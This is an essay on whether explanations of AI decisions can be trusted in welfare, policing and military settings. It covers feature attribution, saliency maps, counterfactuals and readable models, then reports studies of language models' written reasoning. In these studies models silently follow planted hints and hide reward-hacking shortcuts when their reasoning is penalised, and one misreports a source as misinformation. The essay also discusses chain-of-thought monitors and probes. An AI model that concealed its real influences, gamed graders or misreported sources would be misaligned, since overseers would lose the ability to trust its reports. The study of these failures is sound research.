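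The best result in "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, was finding a flaw in a classifier that seemed accurate. The classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94 per cent of unseen posts right. LIME showed that in one case it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The explanation did not have to be exactly right to be useful here, because the researchers could confirm the problem by counting words. Finding a flaw like this is much easier than giving a claimant the true reasons for one decision.

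### Saliency maps and randomised weights

The simplest saliency map is a gradient. The program calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and colours the pixels with the largest effects. Several variants are meant to reduce the noise. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. GradCAM uses a late layer of the network and produces a coarse patch of colour. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the layers, which gives sharp, attractive outlines.

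A sharp outline in a saliency map is poor evidence that the map explains the model faithfully. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map that explains a model should change if the model changes. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, until nothing the network had learned was left, and compared the map at each stage with the original. Gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from a method that combines it with GradCAM, stayed much the same throughout. An operator could therefore see a convincing outline of a tank in a map from a network that had learned nothing about tanks.

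The direction of Integrated Gradients' attributions (for or against the label) lost any relation to the original almost as soon as the team began randomising the model's layers. But the shape of a bird in one test picture stayed visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, so a person judging by eye could easily have accepted the map.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks got over 95 per cent of the training images right but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. The researchers likened the failed methods to an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model.

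*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the result of the randomisation test depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. A method may therefore fail partly because the test pictures show a single obvious object, which any method would outline. Researchers still use the test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, a classifier designed so that its output can be traced to patches of the image, and found that HiT's maps changed greatly when its weights did.

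Passing shows only that the map depends on the model. The map can still be misleading, and it may leave out most of the reason for the output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a picture of a husky with two almost identical maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps show roughly which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

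### When the methods disagree

If several methods gave the same explanation, that would be some reassurance. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The team then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods on tables, news text and photographs.

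One of the tables came from COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The table had only seven inputs, including age, sex, race and number of prior crimes. Even so, for a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the inputs in partly reversed orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than that for a simpler statistical model, and it was worse for text. Among the top 11 words, most pairs put the same word in the same position less than a tenth of the time.

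The highest and lowest agreement between explanation methods both occurred on photographs. LIME and SHAP agreed closely about patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels.

Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas SHAP compares the case with a background population. Users, however, want one answer. When Krishna and colleagues showed people who work with these tools conflicting explanations of a COMPAS prediction, 86 per cent of responses about how to resolve such conflicts amounted to an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or to not knowing. A model's supplier can also manipulate the explanations that these methods produce for it.

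### What credits cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that it is not generally safe to infer from a feature's credit how the model responds to that feature, though people often do. A large positive credit for income doesn't guarantee that a higher income would raise the score further, and a watermark with no credit may still affect the score.

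Their theorem covers methods that are "complete" (the credits add up to the difference between the score and the baseline) and "linear" (if a model just adds up separate effects, each input's credit depends only on its own effect). SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both. Suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near a given case, such as "a higher income raises the score" and "a higher income lowers it", and sees only the credits. Let sensitivity and specificity be the rates at which the user is right when the one or the other hypothesis holds, taking the worst case over all models that fit it. The theorem states that

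specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves this too.

The proof works because the credits depend on a baseline that may be far from the case. One can keep the model the same near a particular claimant and change it elsewhere to give the credit any value. Two models can therefore produce the same credit but respond in opposite ways to a change in the claimant's income. The two welfare models above are a mild example.

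The theorem applies only to models flexible enough to bend in this way, which include ordinary neural networks but not linear models, whose behaviour all these methods recover correctly. It also describes the worst case, and a network trained on real data might behave better. To test this, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They changed individual inputs by up to 10 per cent of their range and checked whether the credits had predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did much better than chance on images.

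These networks were small by current standards, but I would not expect larger, more flexible ones to be easier to summarise. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate credits can fail even for simple functions with only one group of correlated inputs. It proposes giving credit to groups of inputs instead. In the welfare example, the office would report that the address and the account together added 0.60, which is less detailed than two separate credits but also less misleading.

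Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. They calculate that, if a model's score cannot change too abruptly, roughly 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether it reacts to small changes in ten inputs, with no false alarms and over 90 per cent of real reactions caught. This is practical for a fraud score that takes a millisecond to compute, because the runs would take about 20 seconds. The invented munition contract applied the same idea by requiring that the score fall below the threshold when the highlighted parts of an image were blanked out. However, the score may fall only because a blanked-out image is unlike anything in the training data.

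Faithfulness is also not enough by itself. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that a tautology can be perfectly faithful and still give no information beyond the prediction. For example, the explanation "Your score was high because the model gave you a high score" is true of every model.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation avoids the problem of dividing credit by reporting what the model would do with a different input. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have received one with £45,000. To find such a statement, the program keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for an altered input x′ that minimises

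λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired score and d measures how far x′ is from the real input x. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to the target.

The resulting statement is easy to check and accounts for interactions better than credits do. The claimant in the welfare example would learn that the score would have been 0.30 without the shared account or 0.20 without the change of address, and that either difference alone would have ended the matter.

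There are usually many true counterfactuals, though, and which one a person is given depends on the distance measure. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance test score and race, then asked what would have given each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3. With a plain distance measure, the answer was a test score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, which was correct about the network but no use to the student, because 8.4 is impossible on the usual four-point scale. After the researchers rescaled the measure to allow for how much each input normally varies, the answer was a test score of 34.9 with the same grades, which was also correct and which the student could use.

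In the same experiment, the closest counterfactual for students recorded as black included being white. A supplier that wanted to hide this might have confined its counterfactuals to test scores and still told each of these students something true. Several varied counterfactuals are therefore better than one, as Wachter and colleagues suggest, and a regulator could insist that some of them vary the inputs whose use is most likely to be unlawful.

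A counterfactual also describes only the model. It treats the inputs as if they could change one at a time, but someone who finds a better-paid job may also have to move house, which would change another input. Rudin adds that the smallest change differs from person to person and is hard to combine with facts that aren't in the database. A judge who is told that one fewer prior arrest would have changed a risk score still doesn't know how to adjust the score for the seriousness of the current crime if the database omits it.

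### Models simple enough to read

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks it is a mistake to rely on after-the-fact explanations of a model for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that always matched the model could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user doesn't know where. She would instead use a model that people can read.

Her main example is a rule list for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS produced it from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

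- if the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest;
- otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest;
- otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest;
- otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, this list had similar error rates to COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors. CORELS searches for the list that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty λ for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is hard in principle, but it took under a minute on this data.

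A readable model can still be unjust, but the injustice is harder to hide. The list counts being a young man against a defendant, and it predicts arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol. Defence lawyers can argue about both in court without hiring an expert.

Rudin also uses COMPAS to show how an explanation can mislead. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the score with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks it quite possible that COMPAS does not depend on race, other than through race's correlations with a defendant's age and criminal history. The linear model might therefore match the scores well but misrepresent how COMPAS calculates them. Even then, COMPAS could still have unequal effects. Outsiders had to guess how it worked because the formula was secret. Rudin suspects from the documentation that people could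 understand COMPAS if its owner published it, so the obstacle is commercial rather than mathematical.

The case for readable models depends on whether they are accurate enough. Rudin gives a general reason to expect that they are. Finite data often allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set, and a large set of this kind probably includes a simple model. This is only a conjecture about typical data, but a buyer can test it case by case. Her milder policy proposal would make suppliers do this by requiring anyone who introduces a black-box model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This requirement would be easy to write into a contract, unlike most demands for explainability.

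I think the proposal is clearly right for a welfare office. The hypothetical fraud model has only four possible scores, and a table of them would be completely truthful and shorter than an explanation of SHAP.

### Images, radar and text

The argument is much weaker for inputs that mean little individually. A rule can use entries in a benefits file, such as age and income. But an infrared image of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 brightness values, and no rule about a single value would help anyone recognise a tank. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision and that a short list of pixels would make no sense.

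Her alternative for images is a prototype network. During training it stores typical parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then classifies a new picture by finding parts that resemble the stored ones and adding up the similarities. Early versions were about as accurate as the networks they were based on. The comparison is part of the calculation, so it is more faithful than an explanation added afterwards. But a trained network that nobody can read still determines what counts as similar. An operator might see that a patch of the image resembles a stored gun turret without learning whether the match was due to its shape, its temperature or the ground behind it.

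The words in a text are readable, but each word's meaning depends on the words around it. Rules about single words miss negation and irony, and rules about combinations soon become too numerous to read. Language models can give reasons in plain sentences, but whether those reasons are true is a separate problem.

Radar is a useful case because people also find its images hard to interpret. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes collected along a flight path, and armed forces want software to recognise vehicles in these images. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) divided such images into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding clutter, and used Shapley values to measure how much each region contributed to the networks' output. The networks relied heavily on the clutter, which should be irrelevant. In a related study, *Hierarchical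 Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023), clutter accounted for 55.71 per cent of the contribution in the worst of the networks compared, so that network was apparently recognising vehicles largely by the ground around them.

The researchers call their figure a rough estimate, and it has the weaknesses of Shapley values. But two regions give only four combinations to run, and a tester can check the finding directly by placing the same vehicle against a different background. The figure gives a buyer good grounds to reject the network before anyone uses it on unfamiliar terrain, but it does not give the reason for any single identification, which an operator with 20 seconds to approve a strike would need.

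## Does a language model's written reasoning explain what it does?

Unlike a classifier, a language model can produce reasons for its output in plain sentences. Public bodies can use such models to summarise intelligence, draft official decisions and run agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. Most current models write a chain of thought, sometimes thousands of words long, before they answer. In a benefits case it might list the claimant's income, cite a rule and conclude that the claim fails. This looks very much like the explanation that the explainability rules require.

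A language model's written reasoning may be the only part of the system that a lawyer can read. American national security agencies are adopting more advanced AI, according to Handrinos (2026) in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* warns that such tools shift power from agency lawyers to engineers.

### How a model writes its reasoning

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a short word or part of one. At each step the network processes the text so far and gives every possible next token a probability. Software then picks one and adds it to the text. The reasoning and the answer both come out of this process. If x is the input, c the chain of thought and y the answer, then

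c ~ p(c | x), and then y ~ p(y | x, c)

The answer depends on the input x as well as the reasoning c, so a detail in x can affect the answer without appearing in c. For example, a case file might mention the claimant's nationality, which could have affected the result even if the reasoning discusses only income and savings.

Training does little to prevent this. Developers train reasoning models by having them attempt many problems, scoring the final answers and making the text that led to good scores more likely. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper led by Tomek Korbak, points out that this process does not directly supervise the reasoning. The reasoning only has to help the model reach a rewarded answer, and the model gets no reward for listing everything that influenced that answer.

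### Planting a hint

Nobody can list the true causes of a model's answer, so researchers test its written reasoning by introducing a possible cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning gives the hint as a reason for the answer.

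Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, using hints such as an answer attributed to an expert. Young (2026) reviews this work in *Lie to Me* and reports that the hints changed the models' answers but the explanations did not mention them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning of Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases, and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence of its honesty. The paper also found that when training taught models to exploit hints for a higher score, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

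Young repeated the hint test on 12 models with downloadable weights and 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of them, depending on the model. This rate depended little on model size and more on the kind of hint and the counting method. One method used another language model as a judge of whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other first counted any case with a telltale keyword as an acknowledgement and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of judges.

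| Planted hint | Admitted, by the judge's count | Admitted, by the keyword-first count |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data tags contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone stole this answer from the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

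The professor hint shows how hard it is to set a pass mark. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but the judge often found that it did not give the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer. Under a contract that required models to "disclose influences", the same product could pass or fail depending on whether a mention counted as disclosure. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, nearly double Anthropic's figure, perhaps because Young's hints were blunter and the judge more lenient.

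The final answer reveals less than the reasoning. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the two separately for keywords. In 55.4 per cent of 10,506 hint-following cases, the keywords appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in another 11.8 per cent they appeared in neither. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, followed hints 819 times, and none of those answers contained a keyword. The search is crude, since listed words such as "evaluation" and "pattern" can appear in long reasoning for other reasons, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. A claimant normally sees only the answer. Even the agency may not see the full reasoning, because several commercial suppliers show their customers only a summary.

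*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and warns that checks for particular words can mislead. Its experiments use small models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, but the general point is fair because every explanation leaves something out. That point helps less in a legal setting, where the omitted influence may be the one the law prohibits.

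### Which influences stay hidden

A model can use a simple hint, such as "the answer is B", in a single pass through the network. If working out what a hint recommends takes a long calculation, the model may need to write out the steps. Emmons and colleagues reported in 2025 that Google's Gemini models often followed simple hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning, but seldom did so with hard ones.

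In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated the experiment on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They used science questions that each model could already answer. The simple hint was a tag containing a wrong answer, and the hard hint was a rule the model had to work through to find the wrong answer. GPT-5.5 silently followed the simple hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer without a hint. With hard hints, the excess fell to 5 points. Opus 4.8 still followed hard hints often, but almost always said so. The experiment does not show whether models that ignored a hard hint could not decode it or were just less inclined to follow it once they had to reason about it.

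Which tasks are hard also differs between models. Most of the eleven models need written working to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 barely needs it. A buyer would therefore have to repeat the test for each product, and probably for each new version.

The division between simple and hard influences is a problem for government use because discrimination law and military lawyers are mostly concerned with simple influences, which models can follow without mentioning them in their reasoning. Neither marking a claimant down for a foreign surname nor deferring to a senior officer's remark requires any calculation. An agent that sabotages a task over many steps, by contrast, would probably have to write down some of its plan.

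Influences are also harder to detect in a model's written reasoning when they come from a file. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with signs of the user's politics or other leanings. The signs were worded identically whether they appeared in the user's message or a software tool returned them, as when an agent opens an email. When the answer matched the user's leanings, all 15 models were less likely to write that they had decided to tailor it if the signs had come through the tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. An agent that reads case files or intercepted messages gets nearly all its information through tools.

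*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined the reasoning of models that were instructed to report faithfully what a source said. When sources were labelled "opposing", a Claude Sonnet model justified departing from the task in 65.1 per cent of its reasoning traces, typically by calling the source misinformation, and then misreported it. The older GPT-4o more often discussed the document's structure and altered the content without comment. An intelligence analyst who wants to know exactly what a hostile broadcast claimed might get a softened version from either model. Someone who knew the original instruction could detect the change from Claude's reasoning, but to anyone else that reasoning would look like responsible caution.

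### What happened when Google penalised the wrong text

In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means satisfying the automatic grader without doing the task, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test cases. The run was small and was not part of the training of any released model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

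Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

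Less direct pressure can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that when training included a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model's way of writing, some models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt. Dhoot and colleagues followed one model, OLMo-3, through its stages of training. After a stage that imitated example answers, it often worked out the right answer, identified the conflict with the hint and wrote that it was deferring to the hint. After the next stage, which trained it on pairs of answers with one marked as better, it followed hints less often. When it followed one, it tended to argue for the hinted answer and present it as its own conclusion. This is only one family of models, but it shows how training can make an explanation look better while making it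 less truthful.

A buyer can create the same pressure through a contract. Suppose a welfare office rejects any draft decision whose reasoning mentions something irrelevant, such as the rude tone of a claimant's letter, and the supplier trains the model until its drafts pass. The easiest thing for the model to learn may be to stop mentioning the tone, even if the tone still affects its decisions. The office would then lose its best warning of the problem.

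The office would do better to test the influence directly. It could run 1,000 recorded files with the rude letter and again with a polite one, and count how many decisions change. It would also need to run identical files twice, because a model's answers vary by chance. The contract could then limit the changes beyond that chance rate to, say, 1 per cent of files. This test works only for influences that somebody thinks to check, and unedited reasoning is a good place to find candidates. The contract could therefore also prohibit the supplier from training on the content of the reasoning, and require access to the full text instead of a summary.

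### Reading the computation itself

Researchers can also ignore the text and study the numbers inside the network, called activations. They train a second network to rewrite these as a combination of "features", most of them inactive at any moment. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a city or a sum ending in 5. Circuit tracing then estimates how much each active feature strengthens or weakens later ones, which produces a diagram of the steps from question to answer. To check the diagram, researchers suppress a feature and see whether the answer changes as expected.

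In March 2025, Anthropic published an example of a language model misdescribing its own calculation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. When a user asked how it had reached 95, the model described the standard method of adding the digits and carrying the one, which is correct but was not the method it had used.

Anthropic's researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the diagrams captured only a fraction of the computation. The diagrams also describe a simplified substitute for the network, and in tests on a smaller model the substitute chose the same next token as the original about half the time. Interpreting the diagram for a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours, and a benefits file may contain thousands of words.

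Newer work often uses probes, which need less computation. These are small classifiers that read a fact from the activations, such as the answer the model is about to give. Young cites two results from 2026. Boppana and colleagues found that models often settle on an answer early and continue to write reasoning that no longer affects it. Ye and colleagues found that the text has less and less effect on the answer after the first 70 to 85 per cent of the reasoning. An auditor could therefore use a probe to detect reasoning that does not affect the answer. The probe would not show what determined the answer, and it requires access to the network's internals, which suppliers of closed models rarely give customers.

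### Evidence, but a poor record

The strongest case for using written reasoning is to detect misconduct. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that because training does not directly supervise the reasoning, it may contain things that the final output would hide, such as an intention to misbehave. OpenAI researchers found this in practice, reporting in *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) that an ordinary language model was very effective at catching shortcuts by reading another model's reasoning.

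In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) gave two reasons to expect such results: models have to write out their working on difficult tasks, and they struggle to suppress information even when told to. The second reason looks weaker now. According to Cheng, a benchmark released since then showed that Gemini 3.1 Pro could control the content of its reasoning very well, which nobody knew when the model came out. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

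An admission in the reasoning is therefore much stronger evidence than the lack of one. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 10 per cent of tasks and never mentions one it hasn't taken. If its reasoning mentions no shortcut, the estimated chance that it took one falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent using the silent share at the start of Google's run, but only to about 4 per cent using the share at the end. An investigator should follow up every admission but should not clear a system because its reasoning contains none.

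The EU's Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure "actually applied" to a person's data, and a chain of thought alone cannot establish what that procedure was. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) go further in *Suspicious Minds*, arguing that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability. A human caseworker's letter may also leave out the real reason for a refusal, but a court can question the caseworker under oath. If someone asks a model why it refused a claim, it generates another text in the same way as the first.

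How a model reached its decision matters less when a fixed rule determines the correct answer. If the law refuses a benefit to anyone with savings above a set limit, an official can check the claimant's savings, sign the refusal letter and take responsibility for the reasons. If the savings exceed the limit, the refusal is correct however the model arrived at it. This approach doesn't work for discretionary decisions, such as which of 500 claimants to investigate or which of several vehicles to watch, because an official could find a respectable reason for nearly any choice afterwards.

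## Do explanations and human review catch the machine's mistakes?

An official who signs a refusal letter drafted by a model should notice when the draft is wrong. Many rules on high-stakes AI depend on this kind of review, and they require explanations partly to make mistakes easier to spot. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) state the underlying assumption that people can intervene effectively only if they understand how the system reaches its decisions.

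Researchers can test whether explanations and human review catch a model's mistakes because, unlike an official at work, they know the right answers. They give people advice from the model, make sure some of it is wrong, and vary what else people see. An explanation helps if people who see it reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice.

### Experiments with explanations

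DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a four-year programme on explainable AI that ended in 2021. Its teams tested their methods on about 12,700 people, 10,800 of whom took part unsupervised. In a set of slides summarising the results, the programme's manager reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions (Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*). The explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Turek also reported that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, particularly in unusual cases, but gave no figures for this.

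In one of the programme's studies, radiologists saw example images chosen to explain how software detected a collapsed lung. They became better at predicting the software's answer than at diagnosing the condition. Being able to predict the answer does not help a reviewer decide when to overrule it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found a similar gap in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple formula, which used either two or eight facts about each flat. Some participants could see the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, for example, while others saw only the price it produced. Everyone saw the same flats and, with one exception, the same predicted prices, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers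 presented the formula.

People who could see the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what it would predict. However, they followed it no more closely than others did on ordinary flats, where following it would have made them more accurate. The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula priced it too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't, even though the formula on their screens showed the reason for it.

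Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, participants priced every flat themselves before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula became better at correcting the model. In another, the researchers added a note saying that the flat was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

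The faults of SHAP or saliency maps did not cause these results, because the formula was the model itself and therefore a perfectly faithful explanation. The results also show a limit to what Rudin's readable models can achieve. A clerk going through a queue of files may miss a flaw in a short list of rules that a defence lawyer with a week to prepare can find.

Explanations can also make people more accurate just by persuading them to agree with a model that is usually right. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies reporting a benefit had used models far more accurate than their users. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people using the model were right 74.6 per cent of the time, which was better than people alone (51.1 per cent) but worse than the model alone (87.0 per cent).

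Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, book reviews or logic questions from a law school admission test. On beer reviews, people alone got 82 per cent right and the model 84 per cent. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence beat both, with 89 per cent. When the display also highlighted the words behind the answer, people got 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when an expert wrote them.

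On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the model. Of 409 comments the team analysed, 17 described using an explanation to test the model's reasoning, and 29 described using the highlights to read faster.

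Book reviews were an exception: explaining the model's answer improved people's accuracy by 5 per cent on the cases it got wrong, possibly because most people could spot those mistakes unaided. This may partly reconcile the study with DARPA's more hopeful finding. An explanation can expose an error if the reviewer can check the explanation independently. A caseworker who learns that a model counted a closed bank account as savings can look up the account. An operator looking at a highlighted patch of a blurred infrared image may have nothing to compare it with.

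### Adding a person to the system

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23), where g is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. Explanations made no significant difference.

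Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people identified 81 per cent of birds correctly and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. This is a problem for rules that require human review, since agencies often buy a model because it outperforms their staff.

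Newer systems show the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents collected 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. This time, people gained more over working alone when the AI explained its answers. This finding is exploratory, since experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. It also fits Bansal and colleagues' results, because explanations that make people agree with the AI more often will improve their scores whenever the AI is usually right.

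A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may well be worth keeping if they stop one strike on a hospital, and a pooled score would not reflect that.

### Soldiers, police and judges

Many participants in such experiments are online workers with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, a 2025 review, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four gave experts tasks that matched their expertise. Three of the other nine also gave experts realistic tasks, and those three found much weaker evidence of bias. Professionals may therefore be better reviewers than most laboratory results suggest, although this inference rests on only seven studies.

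Evidence on military tasks is scarcer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was correct and whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested.

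People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, and more often if the adviser was said to be well tested. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But their measure counts a change from wrong to right the same as a change from right to wrong, so these figures show how readily people defer to advice, not how many errors they miss.

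In May 2025, cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same experiment. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, and found the cadets less prone to automation bias. They think military education and experience with AI may be the reason, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers answering a survey that typically took 12 minutes, so the result is encouraging about training but is weak evidence of how tired officers would perform in a war.

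A highly accurate system may also be harder to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If so, improving a model would reduce the number of errors but make reviewers more likely to miss each one that remains.

In practice, officials sometimes trust a system too much and sometimes override it badly. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, which shows that a reviewer can disagree with a system often and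 still make its decisions worse. Review worked better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

### Three hundred recommendations a day

Suppose a reviewer in an invented welfare office sees 300 recommendations a day, each to approve or refuse a claim, and 3 per cent of them are wrong. At 30 seconds each, the review takes two and a half hours without a break. There are nine errors to find among 291 correct recommendations. The number that gets through depends on the share the reviewer detects:

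| Errors detected | Errors passed per day | Errors passed in 220 working days |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 198 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 594 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 990 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 1,584 |

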